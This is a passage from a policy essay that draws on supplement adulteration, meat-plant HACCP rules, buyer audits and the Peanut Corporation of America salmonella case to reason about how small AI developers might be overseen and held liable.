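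These results don't show how common adulteration is, because the FDA hasn't disclosed how many products it tested and looked mainly where it expected trouble. For the same reasons, dividing 776 by the number of products on the market, which gives roughly 1%, doesn't produce a meaningful rate. Between 2014 and 2016, at least 73% of the adulterated products came from online purchases or international mail, so the results are weak evidence about what pharmacies sell. Trends are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the muscle-building products date from 2009 and 2010. The later drop may have occurred because a mass recall in 2009 scared off sellers, or because the FDA turned its attention to other products.

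Laboratory studies have the opposite problem, because researchers often choose products they already suspect. Jagim and colleagues found that 14% to 50% of samples in such studies contained steroids or other substances banned in sport. The upper end of that range is surely too high for supplements in general.

### Voluntary certification

A careful manufacturer can pay for independent certification of its supplements from USP, a non-profit that sets quality standards for medicines, or NSF, which writes safety standards for consumer products. NSF's standard covers whether a product contains what its label claims and whether it contains contaminants or hidden drugs.

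Athletes have an unusually strong reason to look for certified products, because anti-doping rules hold them responsible for a positive test even if the drug came from a mislabelled supplement, and they can lose the right to compete. Jagim and colleagues therefore advise athletes to choose products that an outside programme has verified. Ordinary customers face no such penalty, so they have less reason to pay extra for certification. A company that hides sibutramine in its capsules also has a strong reason not to apply for it.

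Retailers can require testing from their suppliers, as large buyers do in the meat industry. The pharmacy chain CVS announced in 2019 that it would require outside testing of all the vitamins and supplements it sold. This protects CVS's customers, but a company whose products fail can still sell them elsewhere.

Many such companies seem to sell on Amazon. NOW, an Illinois supplement manufacturer, has spent nine years buying lesser-known brands online and testing them in its own laboratory and an independent one. SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Independent testing program reveals subpar quality of dietary supplements sold on Amazon* quotes the company as saying that nearly all the brands it tested were sold almost entirely on Amazon.

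### Amazon's testing demands

Amazon began with the riskiest products, requiring supplements for sexual enhancement, weight management, bodybuilding, sports nutrition and joint health to pass outside tests for hidden drugs. It separately required proof that the factory follows the FDA's manufacturing rule, and in December 2025 it extended that requirement to all supplements, according to NutraIngredients' *Amazon expands TIC cGMP requirement to all supplement products, plus fast-track option* (2025). Amazon contacts sellers in stages, and each then has 90 days to start the process.

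Amazon requires outside verification every year and can remove the listings of sellers who don't provide it, according to its policy page *Dietary supplements*. It doesn't accept a clean FDA inspection as proof. *Amazon's Third-Party Supplement Testing Mandate Explained*, by Quattrone, Boiani and Melanson, lists seven approved testing companies as of January 2026. Sellers used to submit the documents themselves, but these companies now send the results straight to Amazon, which makes certificates harder to forge. Products certified by USP, NSF and some other organisations can go through a faster check.

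Amazon's requirements apply to every company that sells supplements on its site, while FDA inspectors visit a few hundred facilities a year. In principle, the requirements therefore reach far more companies than the FDA does, but the results so far are poor.

| Product | When NOW bought it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphatidylserine | 2020 | 36 of 43 samples failed |
| St John's wort | August 2025 | Only NOW's own brand passed, out of 22 |
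| Oregano oil | February 2026 | 14 of 35 products met their label claim |
| Vitamin C gummies | June 2026 | All 5 established brands passed; 12 of 25 others had almost no vitamin C |

The St John's wort result comes from Vitamin Retailer's *NOW Testing of St. John's Wort Reveals Widespread Failure*, and the oregano oil result comes from NutraIngredients' *NOW testing of oregano oil sold on Amazon yields 'disappointing' results* (2026). McEvoy (2026), in *Nearly Half of Vitamin C Gummies in NOW's Latest Testing Round Fail*, reports that the five worst brands each advertised at least 1,000 milligrams of vitamin C, but their gummies contained less than 2 milligrams.

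NOW competes with the brands it tests and chooses ones it suspects, so these failure rates don't describe Amazon as a whole. ConsumerLab, which mostly tests popular brands, finds that about one in five products falls short. Still, an independent laboratory also tested the gummies, and a product with under 1% of its advertised vitamin C clearly fails. A NOW executive told the magazine Taste for Life that one brand had failed 11 consecutive tests, which means it was still on sale after the first ten failures.

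It is too early to judge the December 2025 extension, because Amazon may not yet have contacted every seller whose products NOW bought. But the earlier demands had been in force for some time when NOW's chief executive, Jim Emme, complained that the programme "seems to only work with the honest brands".

A plausible reason is that sellers send samples to the testing company themselves, so a dishonest seller can do what Vitarine did and submit one product for testing while selling another. A factory certificate doesn't prevent this, since it covers how the factory operates and not what is in each bottle. Amazon could stop much of this cheating by buying products anonymously for testing, as NOW does with two bottles of each.

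### The industry's case

Supplement companies argue that the manufacturing rule raised standards and that most of their products carry little risk. Kerksick and colleagues, one of whom worked for the supplement maker Dymatize, make both arguments. They write that the market improved as companies began to check suppliers, control documents and test the identity of ingredients.

The fall in US citations from 61.5% to 47.6% over ten years is consistent with this, as are the passing results of the five established vitamin C brands in NOW's test. But those brands may have been careful before 2010 too. Inspection records aren't enough to judge the rule's effect, which would require tests of similar products from before and after it.

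The argument about risk is stronger. Kerksick and colleagues cite a report from US poison centres that recorded no deaths from supplements in 2013, compared with 1,692 from drugs. Prescription drugs lead to about 2.3 million emergency visits a year, while a widely cited estimate for supplements is 23,000. More than half of adults take supplements, so that estimate works out to roughly one visit a year for every 5,000 users.

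The adjusted figure of 3,266 visits that Kerksick and colleagues prefer excludes too much. It leaves out older people who choked on pills, people who had allergic reactions and children who swallowed too many vitamins, though supplements harmed all of them. It also leaves out substances that don't legally count as supplements, which could exclude the products with hidden drugs. Official reports probably miss many cases as well. Over three years, poison centres received at least 1,000 more reports of harm from supplements than the FDA did. Patients with liver damage may also not think to mention a herbal capsule.

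Average risk can be low even when some products are very dangerous. A multivitamin from a well-known company and a weight-loss pill containing sibutramine are both sold as supplements, but the manufacturing rule influences the multivitamin company far more than the company selling the pill. A similar rule for AI would probably help with a firm like Ashby, which weakens refusals without meaning to, but it would do little about a developer who removes them on purpose and publishes the model under a false name.

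## Meat and poultry plants: rules phased in by size, and buyers' requirements

Federal inspectors check American meat and poultry plants, as they check supplement factories, but many plants also have large customers that run their own tests and send auditors. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has surveyed hundreds of plants about federal inspection and customers' requirements, and its surveys are some of the best evidence on whether rules and customers can get small firms to adopt costly safety practices.

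### The Jack in the Box outbreak

In early 1993 a Seattle paediatrician noticed an unusual number of children with bloody diarrhoea. Health investigators soon traced the illness to hamburgers from the fast-food chain Jack in the Box. The meat contained E. coli O157:H7, a strain of gut bacteria that can cause kidney failure. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the outbreak involved 73 restaurants in four states, made 700 people ill and killed four children. Stearns (2004) points out in *An E. Coli Outbreak At a Chain Restaurant* that the patties had come from one of the chain's longtime suppliers. The restaurants hadn't cooked them thoroughly enough to kill the bacteria.

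Over the next 18 months the company lost about $160 million in sales and other costs. It settled every customer's lawsuit out of court, paying more than $15 million to the family of one child with brain damage. Its shareholders also sued. Few customers would have known who made the patties, so the restaurant chain's reputation presumably suffered most.

Jack in the Box hired David Theno, who had reduced salmonella at a poultry company, to run its safety programme. The chain suspended its contracts with all its patty suppliers and wrote new specifications, which only two companies met. According to Food Safety News' *Jack in the Box and the Decline of E. coli* (2013), it went from no testing for bacteria to a random test every 15 minutes, and it dropped plants that had repeated E. coli problems. Its new contracts covered the suppliers' quality-control costs.

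### A safety plan for hamburger patties

Theno's method was hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), which NASA and the food company Pillsbury developed in the 1960s to protect astronauts from food poisoning. A plant can't test every hamburger, and samples can miss harmful bacteria, which are often present in only a few places in a batch. So under HACCP, a plant works out where in its process contamination could enter or grow, and controls those points.

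Texas American Foodservice, one of the two suppliers that met the new specifications, made 150 million pounds of ground beef a year. The table applies the seven steps of HACCP to the most important control point in the company's system, as the USDA Economic Research Service describes it.

| Step | At Texas American |
|---|---|
| Identify the hazards | Bacteria in beef trimmings, which grinding spreads through the batch |
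| Find the critical control points | The arrival of trimmings at the plant |
| Set a limit for each point | No warmer than 40°F (about 4°C) |
| Monitor it | Take the temperature of the 2,000-pound bins as they arrive |
| Decide what to do if something exceeds the limit | Reject the bin |
| Keep records | Record each supplier's results and review them monthly |
| Verify that the plan works | Test every 3,000-pound batch of ground beef for E. coli O157:H7, then sample the finished patties |

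The plant had no step that killed bacteria, such as steam treatment, so it relied on clean trimmings. If a supplier's meat tested above the standard, Texas American told the supplier immediately and tested that supplier's deliveries more intensively. Jack in the Box also specified which plants could supply the companies that made its patties, so its requirements reached firms it didn't buy from directly.

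Texas American set a bacteria threshold that it considered low enough to prevent an outbreak, rather than aiming for zero. Its most sensitive test could detect a single cell in 125 grams of meat, and rejecting everything that tested positive could have meant rejecting 30% to 65% of production, depending on the region and season. AI developers also choose their own danger thresholds, but Texas American had a customer that knew the subject and could run its own tests on the product.

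Texas American estimated that the programme cost between 0.1 and 1 cent per pound once established and reduced the risk from its raw patties by 80%. It also attributed at least a quarter of its new sales opportunities to the programme. With 430 employees, the company counted as small under USDA rules, but it was far larger than a typical local slaughterhouse.

### The 1996 rule and its deadlines

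In July 1996 the USDA required HACCP plans in nearly all meat and poultry plants. Plants also had to write and follow daily sanitation procedures. Slaughter plants had to test for generic E. coli, a sign of faecal contamination. Slaughter plants and producers of raw ground meat also had to meet limits on salmonella.

Plants of every size had to follow the sanitation procedures and run the E. coli tests from January 1997. The deadline for a HACCP plan depended on size. Plants with 500 or more employees had until January 1998, and those with 10 to 499 had until January 1999. Very small plants, with fewer than 10 employees or less than $2.5 million in annual sales, had until January 2000. As in the later supplement rule, small firms got extra time but no permanent exemption.

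Exempting very small plants would have excluded about 3,400 of the roughly 6,200 plants under federal inspection. The USDA instead tried to make it easier for them to comply by setting up a telephone hotline, providing translators and handbooks, and publishing model HACCP plans for plants to adapt.

### What the rule cost

The USDA's inspection agency had predicted that the rule would cost the industry less than $50 million a year. Ollinger, Moore and Chandran (2004), in *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, estimated that plants spent about $380 million a year between 1996 and 2000, plus $570 million on long-term investments. The agency had counted mainly planning, testing, records and some equipment, and left out the extra workers that plants needed to comply. Even the higher cost was well below the $1.9 billion a year that government economists expected the rule to save by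 reducing illness.

Complying with the rules cost small plants much more per pound of meat than large ones. The smallest fifth of cattle slaughter plants spent an average of 5.5 cents per pound on investment and 2.3 cents on running costs, while the largest fifth spent 0.9 cents and 0.8 cents. These averages come from only 17 small plants and 27 large ones, but the pattern was similar for pigs and poultry.

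Much of the burden was paperwork. One plant with 18 employees made so many products, from fresh cuts to ready-to-eat meat, that it had to write 19 HACCP plans. Nine employees met for an hour or two every week or two for 14 months, and another person worked half-time on the plans for two and a half years. The manager put the labour cost at well over $100,000, or more than $5,500 per employee.

At the smallest cattle slaughter plants, 48% of managers named the HACCP plan as the most costly part of the rule, but only 16% considered it the most useful for controlling bacteria. Only 7% named the written sanitation procedures as the most costly part, and 41% considered them the most useful. Managers have an interest in complaining about paperwork and may not notice the problems a plan prevents. Still, their answers suggest that a regulator with limited goodwill among small firms might start with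 sanitation procedures.

Ollinger and colleagues expected medium-sized plants to be hurt most. The smallest plants often sell specialities and can raise their prices, but a medium-sized plant that sells ordinary cuts has to match the prices of much larger competitors whose costs have barely changed.

Hooker, Nayga and Siebert (2002), in *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit*, surveyed 71 small and very small meat processors in Texas in 1999. On average, the firms put the cost of complying at nearly 5 cents per pound, while the USDA had forecast about 0.3 cents. Very small firms reported higher costs than small ones, after accounting for sales or number of employees. About 27% of the firms expected to drop some products, and 8% planned to stop selling inspected meat and only process animals for their owners, which the rule exempted. Most of the firms hadn't yet reached their compliance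 deadline, so their answers were largely forecasts, and firms that dislike a new rule may overestimate its cost.

### Plant closures

None of these studies counts the plants that closed because of the rule, and it would be difficult to separate them from plants that closed for other reasons. The number of meat processing plants in Texas fell by about 53% between 1982 and 1996, before any plant had to have a HACCP plan.

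Plant closures before the rule show where customers penalized poor sanitation. *Managing for Safer Food* (Ollinger 2003) compared plants' sanitation records with whether they stayed in business. Large slaughter plants and meat processors of every size were more likely to close if they had poor records. But doing sanitation tasks badly seemed to improve small slaughter plants' chances of survival, probably because they saved money and lost few customers. If so, inspection mattered most at small slaughter plants, since they had little market incentive to be careful.

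The rule may also have given plants more reason to ignore it, since a firm saves more by ignoring a rule that costs more to follow, unless inspectors catch it. Ollinger projected that a plant with about twice the average number of poorly performed HACCP tasks would spend about $500,000 less on controlling its process than a plant with an average record.

### The audit of very small plants

Five years after the last deadline, government auditors visited 15 very small plants. All 15 had HACCP plans, but the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point Implementation at Very Small Plants* (2005) reports faults in the plans at nine plants. Six plants had left at least one production step shown on their own flowcharts out of their hazard analysis. At two plants, a contractor without proper training had written the plan.

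The plants had faults in practice as well as on paper. Six had inadequate sanitation procedures or hadn't kept proper records of following them, and seven had repeated violations they hadn't adequately corrected. Auditors found food left in machinery and paint flaking above areas where workers handled meat. At one plant they saw live rodents twice in two days, although inspectors had cited it twice for rodents in the past year.

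Regular inspectors missed many of the problems or didn't record them. Over a year, they wrote up only one fault in a HACCP plan across all 15 plants. At one plant, a specialist from the inspection agency found 15 faults in one day, while the regular inspector had recorded none. The regular inspector later told the auditors that writing up violations wasn't an effective way to fix them.

Specialist visits appear to have helped. At another plant, a one-day review found 13 faults. The plant corrected them, and the auditors later found no problems with its HACCP plan or sanitation procedures. Very small firms may need someone to explain what is wrong with a plan as much as they need extra time to write it. A small AI developer copying a leading lab's safety framework would probably need the same help, since it could easily copy the headings but miss a hazard specific to its own product.

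The inspection agency objected that 15 plants were less than 0.3% of the country's small and very small plants. The auditors replied that records from hundreds of other plants showed similar problems. The agency is right that nine out of 15 does not establish a national rate. But the finding about inspectors is harder to dismiss, because specialists and regular inspectors looked at the same plants and reached very different conclusions.

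### The USDA's safety index

A HACCP plan is a minimum, and many plants do more. Beginning in 2001, the USDA sent a questionnaire to 1,725 plants to find out which ones, and its Economic Research Service analysed 987 replies. About 40 questions covered five activities: safety equipment, bacteria testing, careful hide removal, sanitation, and plant operations.

The researchers gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. For example, a plant scored 0 if it sanitised its drains once a week, 0.33 if it did so more often but less than daily, 0.66 if it did so at least daily but less than once a shift, and 1 if it did so more than once a shift. A plant's rating was its average score across the questions. Suppose a plant has a steam pasteuriser for carcasses (1), tests for E. coli O157:H7 (1), sanitises its drains daily (0.66), doesn't reward workers for reporting contamination (0) and has a vacuum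 system where it removes hides (1). Its rating on these five questions would be 3.66 divided by 5, or 0.73.

This method gives a million-dollar pasteuriser the same weight as a reward scheme for workers, because the researchers had too little information to rank most of the practices. The index also relies on plants' own descriptions of their practices, and it doesn't measure how many bacteria are in their meat. The table gives the average ratings for cattle slaughter plants, where "small" means the smallest fifth and "large" the largest fifth.

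| Activity | Small plants | Large plants | Without buyer requirements | With buyer requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Equipment | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Testing | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Removing hides | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Sanitation | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Running the plant | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Number of plants | 48 | 49 | 128 | 98 |

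A plant counted as having buyer requirements if major customers tested its products for bacteria or demanded stricter hygiene or handling than the government did. For each activity, the gap between plants with and without such customers is almost the same as the gap between large and small plants. Large plants are also the most likely to have demanding customers, so the two comparisons may partly measure the same difference.

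### Why small plants invest less

Small plants are furthest behind in equipment and testing, where much of the cost is fixed. A machine that heats carcasses enough to kill bacteria can cost more than $1 million. Suppose a plant uses one for five years, with two eight-hour shifts a day for 240 days a year, or 19,200 hours in total. At $1 million, the machine would cost about $0.52 per animal at a plant that slaughters 100 animals an hour, and about $26 per animal at a plant that slaughters two an hour. This leaves out maintenance and floor space, which would probably widen the gap. A manufacturer could design a smaller machine, but the researchers knew of none for sale.

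Cleaning knives costs the same per animal in a plant of any size, because each carcass takes a worker the same time. The researchers estimated the cost at $2.40 per animal in both plants, although their own figures (ten minutes of work at $12 an hour) give $2.00. This helps explain why small plants nearly match large ones on sanitation. Testing an AI model for help with biological weapons is more like buying the pasteuriser, because the cost is largely fixed and so is a greater burden for a small developer.

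Small plants also scored somewhat lower on cheap practices, so cost doesn't fully explain the gap. The USDA Economic Research Service suggests that small plants have more forgiving customers. A large plant sells standard cuts that a supermarket can easily get elsewhere, so it can lose a big contract over one lapse. A small plant may sell fresher meat or special cuts to buyers who have few alternatives and would rather help it fix a problem than switch suppliers.

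Small plants also cause smaller outbreaks. Suppose a worker cuts open an animal's intestines just after the hourly cleaning and this contaminates every carcass until the next cleaning. That would be 100 carcasses at a plant that slaughters 100 animals an hour, but only two at a plant that slaughters two. If the trimmings from each carcass go into a separate bin, and the plant mixes each bin with 20 others to make ground beef, the large plant will contaminate about 2,000 bins and the small plant about 40. Health officials are much more likely to notice the larger outbreak and trace it to its source.

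The same reasoning applies to a small chatbot company. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 1,000, a company with 2,000 users will have two cases, which nobody may ever connect. A company with 100 million users will have 100,000 cases, and journalists and lawyers will probably find some of them.

However, a low rating doesn't prove that a small plant's meat is more dangerous. Owners of small plants often supervise the work themselves and can slow production to deal with a problem. When a plant handles only a few animals a day, careful cleaning and close attention may achieve what a large plant needs expensive machines to do. A small AI developer can sometimes simplify its job too, for example by limiting a chatbot to questions about deliveries.

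### Whether demanding customers make plants safer

The USDA Economic Research Service concluded that buyers' requirements were a key reason plants invested in safety. Large restaurant chains such as McDonald's and Burger King spend heavily on their brands, so they set standards for suppliers and enforce them with tests and audits. Suppliers that comply get a higher price or guaranteed sales, which lets them recover the cost of safety equipment that consumers never see.

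Some restaurant chains demanded more of their suppliers than the government did as a buyer. The restaurant news site QSRweb, citing USA Today, reported that Jack in the Box, McDonald's and Burger King sampled ground beef every 15 minutes, five to ten times as often as the USDA tested beef for schools.

Scores among processors of cooked meat also suggest that buyers influence what plants do. Processors with buyer requirements scored much higher on testing (0.78 against 0.47) and equipment (0.65 against 0.46), but almost the same on sanitation (0.57 against 0.55). Buyers can easily ask for test results, but cleaning is harder to check from a distance. If careful plants had simply attracted demanding buyers, those plants would probably have scored higher on sanitation too. But buyers can usually trace products to the processor that made them, so even processors without buyer requirements may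 have had good reason to keep clean.

Selling under a brand name made little difference by comparison. Pig slaughter plants that said they sold under their own brand scored 0.50, and the others scored 0.44. This is only weak evidence against reputation as a motive, because many plants seem to have misunderstood the question and answered yes if their name was on the shipping box.

Plants with buyer requirements were more likely to have adopted HACCP early, but buyers may not have been the reason. Before the 1996 rule, 49% of cattle slaughter plants with buyer requirements had something like a HACCP programme, compared with 23% of those without. The difference was in the same direction for pigs, poultry and both kinds of meat processing. The researchers asked about plants' customers in 2001 and about their practices before 1996, so a plant could have adopted the programme for its own reasons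 and won a demanding customer afterwards.

Texas American's history supports both explanations. It had hired a quality-control expert in 1992 and begun looking for better tests before the Jack in the Box outbreak, which is largely why it could meet the new specifications. Jack in the Box chose a supplier that was already careful. But the chain also set standards, paid for quality control and worked with the company as it developed its testing programme, so Texas American probably ended up safer than it would have been otherwise. The suppliers that failed to meet the specifications may have improved later or sold the same meat to less demanding buyers.

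A later survey allowed a better comparison of plants of similar size. In *Food Safety Audits, Plant Characteristics, and Food Safety Technology Use*, Ollinger, Muth and colleagues (2011) used answers from about 1,300 plants in 2004 and 2005 to build a similar index covering a longer list of practices. They compared plants that had outside audits with plants that didn't.

| Slaughter plants | With audits | Without audits |
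|---|---|---|
| Cattle, largest fifth | 0.55 (45 plants) | 0.46 (6) |
| Cattle, smallest fifth | 0.39 (7) | 0.31 (43) |
| Pigs, largest fifth | 0.47 (40) | 0.44 (11) |
| Pigs, smallest fifth | 0.37 (5) | 0.30 (44) |
| Poultry, smallest fifth | 0.36 (17) | 0.23 (21) |

Audited plants scored higher in every row, so size can't explain the whole difference. The result is strongest for small poultry plants. For pig plants, neither difference in the overall rating was statistically significant, and only seven of the smallest cattle plants had audits.

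The comparison still can't show that audits or customers caused the difference. Ollinger and colleagues say they found only an association and didn't account for other influences, such as what a plant produces. Some plants also arranged their own audits. Cattle slaughter plants audited only by someone they had hired averaged 0.46, those audited only by customers averaged 0.41, and those with both kinds of audit averaged 0.55. A manager who pays for an audit that nobody demanded probably cares about safety already. Audits also don't guarantee safe food, as the Peanut Corporation of America case would later show.

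Following plants over time would give better evidence, by showing whether their practices improved after they gained a demanding customer and slipped after they lost one. Until someone does this, the most likely explanation is that buyers both choose careful suppliers and make them more careful, though how much each effect contributes is unknown.

### Small firms without demanding customers

Even if buyers' requirements work well, they may not reach the firms that most need them. In the 2011 study, 86% of the smallest cattle slaughter plants had no outside audits, compared with 12% of the largest. Audited plants produced at least 90% of output, but customers of a small plant without audits had to rely on its owner and the government inspector.

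Ashby, the ten-person company with a customer-service chatbot, could be in either position. If it wins a contract with a large furniture chain, the chain could specify which open-weight models Ashby may start from, much as Jack in the Box approved the plants that supplied its patty makers. The chain could also require a new test of the chatbot's refusals after every round of fine-tuning, and send its own test messages without warning. Ashby could afford this work if the contract paid for it.

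A shop with five employees probably wouldn't ask for any of this. It has no one who knows how to test a chatbot, and Ashby wouldn't change its methods to keep such a small order. The shop may also not realise there is anything to check; even Jack in the Box didn't test for bacteria until four children had died.

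## The Peanut Corporation of America: audits and lawsuits against a small firm

Unlike most of the smallest slaughterhouses, the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) had large customers that required audits. It passed them, but its products still caused one of the largest American food poisoning outbreaks of its time.

PCA made peanut butter, peanut paste and chopped nuts at plants in Blakely, Georgia, and Plainview, Texas. According to Flynn's *PCA Peanut Butter Salmonella Outbreak*, the company accounted for at most 2.5% of the industry's peanut purchases. But other companies put its products into crackers, ice cream, dog biscuits and thousands of other foods.

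### The outbreak and the prosecutions

PCA's own tests had found salmonella by June 2007, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by CorpWatch as *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors*, but the company kept selling its products. The head of its auditing company told Food Engineering that after seven positive tests in early 2008, PCA tested again, got negative results and shipped the product. The negative results didn't show that the product was safe. At other times, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*, managers invented certificates declaring food free of dangerous bacteria when nobody had tested it or when tests had found them.

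In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a company that inspects food plants, gave the Blakely plant 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating.

People began to fall ill that September. On 10 November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) noticed 13 salmonella samples from 12 states with the same unusual DNA fingerprint. Without a national database, each state would have seen only one or two unconnected cases. In January 2009 Minnesota officials traced local illnesses to King Nut peanut butter, which PCA made for nursing homes, schools and other institutions. Kellogg recalled its peanut butter crackers a week later, and by the end of the month PCA had recalled everything processed at Blakely since January 2007. Companies eventually recalled 3,918 products.

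The CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009) reports a final count of 714 confirmed illnesses in 46 states, half of them in people under 16. Infection may have contributed to nine deaths. Most people with food poisoning never get a laboratory test, and the CDC projected that the true number of illnesses was above 22,000.

PCA filed for bankruptcy in February 2009. Its insurer, Hartford, provided $12 million for victims and in return was released from further obligations to PCA's creditors. About 120 people shared the money, according to MPR News' *3 Minn. families will share in salmonella settlement* (2010), so most of the 714 confirmed victims got nothing from the fund. Bill Marler, a lawyer for many of the claimants, estimated in *$12 Million to be divided between 123 Peanut Corporation of America Victims* that the claims were worth $8 million to $10 million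 more than the fund held. He expected Kellogg and King Nut to pay the difference.

A jury convicted PCA's owner, Stewart Parnell, in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison in September 2015. His brother Michael, a food broker, got 20 years. Mary Wilkerson, who had worked at the plant as receptionist, office manager and quality assurance manager, got five years for obstruction of justice. Two more managers received prison sentences the following week.

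### Why the audits missed it

Kellogg required PCA to have an audit every year, but PCA hired and paid the auditor. Eugene Hatfield of AIB had won the business in 2007 by contacting the plant's managers. AIB saw no ethical problem because its auditors earned a salary rather than a commission. But audits brought in nearly half of AIB's income, so it still had a reason to keep its clients happy. *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) describes this as a general conflict of interest. Suppliers want the cheapest certificate, and an auditor who wants their business has a reason to be less rigorous.

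The audit was also too narrow to find the problem. Hatfield had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month, and PCA knew when he was coming. He was an expert in fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts readily carry salmonella. His assignment didn't include testing the product. He confirmed that PCA had a testing system but didn't ask for the salmonella results, which would have shown the contamination. When he asked for more time, PCA agreed to pay for it only in future audits. Ollinger and colleagues point out that a plant can earn a good rating while making contaminated food, because the auditor scores only the activities on the list.

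The conflict of interest can't be the whole explanation. In April 2008 a different company, NSF Cook & Thurber, audited the same plant for the insurer AIG, which stood to lose money if the auditors overlooked something. The auditors listed nearly two dozen "minor" problems and gave the plant 91 out of 100. AIG then sold PCA insurance against recall costs, according to PCA's lawyers. State inspectors, whom PCA wasn't paying either, also found only minor problems.

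Nestlé's inspectors did much better than AIB's. Nestlé's staff visited the Blakely plant in 2002 and found rodent droppings, live and dead insects and no plan for hazards such as salmonella. They found similar problems at the Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from PCA, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). These visits took place years before AIB's audit, so the plants may have changed. Still, Nestlé's inspectors worked for the company that would have used the peanuts, and they looked for the hazard that mattered, salmonella. Their findings didn't protect other companies' customers, because they became public only when Congress released them after the outbreak.

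Other customers had warnings they could have followed up. One outside audit had reported that the Georgia plant had no critical control points, so it had no planned step for killing salmonella. According to Ollinger and colleagues, PCA apparently ignored several important recommendations because its customers didn't insist on them. Kellogg also relied on PCA's test certificates. King Nut's chief executive told reporters quoted in Marler's *Kellogg's Audits gave Peanut Corporation of America "an overall superior rating"* that the company sent employees to inspect its larger suppliers but not ones as small as PCA. A co-owner of Vitamin Cottage, a grocery chain that also had to recall products, told Congress that small businesses couldn't afford to audit their suppliers.

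The plant's good audit scores may have made it less safe. When reporters asked workers why they hadn't pursued their own concerns, some cited the audits.

AIB also gave a "superior" rating to a much bigger company, Wright County Egg in Iowa, shortly before the company's eggs made more than 1,800 people ill in 2010. Wright County and another farm recalled 550 million eggs, and federal inspectors found many of Wright County's hen houses filthy, as Food Safety News (2010) reported.

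These cases became famous because the audits failed, and audits that prevent outbreaks don't make the news. Audited meat plants use more safety technology than others, so audits may well be useful on average. But an auditor who only read an AI developer's safety framework and confirmed that the developer ran tests would repeat Hatfield's mistake. The auditor would also need to see the results and run new tests on the model that customers use.

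### When the harm is larger than the firm

Suppose an invented company, Millbrook Nuts, has $2 million in assets and no insurance. An outbreak would cause $40 million of harm, and the chance of one is 2% a year. Regular testing and a better roaster would cost $150,000 a year and cut that chance to 0.5%.

These precautions would prevent an average of $600,000 of harm a year (1.5% of $40 million). But because Millbrook is judgment-proof, the precautions would save its owners an average of only $30,000 a year (1.5% of $2 million). The owners would pay for a cheap measure, such as cleaning the floor more often, but not for the roaster.

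A company with $100 million in assets could pay for the whole outbreak, so it would buy the roaster if victims claimed for all the harm. The table shows what the precautions would be worth per year to each company's owners if victims claimed for all the harm or only a tenth of it.

| Company's assets | Victims claim for all the harm | Victims claim for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $30,000 | $30,000 |
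| $100 million | $600,000 | $60,000 |

If victims claim for only a tenth of the harm, the roaster isn't worth $150,000 to either company. Millbrook's position doesn't change, because $4 million in claims would still bankrupt it.

PCA's finances were similar to Millbrook's. The judge held Stewart Parnell responsible for between $100 million and $200 million in losses to PCA's corporate customers, which is 8 to 17 times the $12 million the insurer paid to victims. This doesn't prove that Parnell made any such calculation. He lost his company and went to prison, and he may have expected never to get caught. Robert LaBudde, a food safety consultant, told the New York Times that having the media trace an outbreak to a company was "rare, like a meteor strike".

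### What victims win in court

Buzby and Frenzen (1999) estimated in *Food Safety and Product Liability* that fewer than one in 10,000 food poisonings led to a lawsuit. They examined 294 cases and found that companies paid compensation in 56% of them, with a median payment of $2,000 before legal fees.

*Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness* (Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco, 2001) covers 175 cases that reached a jury between 1988 and 1997. *Juries Award Higher Amounts for Severe Foodborne Illnesses* (Buzby and Frenzen, 2004) breaks down the results. The average awards are in 1998 dollars and count cases the plaintiff lost as zero.

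| Outcome of the illness | Trials | Won by the victim's side | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 6 | 66.7% | $183,053 |
| Stay in hospital | 60 | 31.7% | $44,713 |
| Less severe illness | 109 | 29.4% | $32,563 |
| All trials | 175 | 31.4% | $41,888 |

Even these averages overstate what a typical case was worth, because two awards made up 51% of all the money. The median award among the 55 winners was $25,560. A larger study, *Penalties for Foodborne Illness* (2015), found similar results in 511 jury trials from 1979 to 2014. Victims won 34.8% of the time, and the median award was $32,264.

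Trials are a poor guide to what companies pay overall, because many cases end in confidential settlements. Companies may prefer to settle the strongest claims, which would leave the weaker ones for juries. But whatever companies pay in settlements, almost no victims sue.

Stricter liability law hasn't clearly made food safer. *Foodborne illnesses and product liability in the U.S.* (Bahalou Horeh, Elbakidze and Sant'Anna, 2022) compared states from 1998 to 2018. Some held producers liable without proof of carelessness and also allowed punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. The study found no significant link between such laws and hospitalisations or deaths. It found more reported illnesses under these laws, possibly because victims had more reason to report them. An earlier study using data from 1990 to 2000 had found fewer reported illnesses.

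The newer result is weak evidence that liability doesn't work. The estimate depends on legal changes in only seven states and the District of Columbia. The figures for hospitalisations and deaths also left out outbreaks that crossed state lines, like PCA's. And a company that sells nationally can face lawsuits in many states, so a change in one state's law may barely affect how it runs its factory.

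### Insurers, buyers and prison

Timothy Lytton, a law professor, calls litigation one of three pillars of the American food safety system, alongside regulation and private standards. His research suggests that lawsuits have much of their effect through insurers and large buyers, which have more to lose than a small producer and can demand that it change its practices.

Between 2013 and 2020, Lytton interviewed 35 insurance professionals about fresh produce farms. In *Using Insurance to Regulate Food Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), he describes underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, charging a farm more until it fixed a safety problem and advising farmers on how to avoid contamination. He argues that insurers have a stronger incentive than auditors to be thorough, because they pay if something goes wrong, and that premiums can fund more inspections as the market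 grows. AIG's experience with PCA shows that this incentive isn't always enough.

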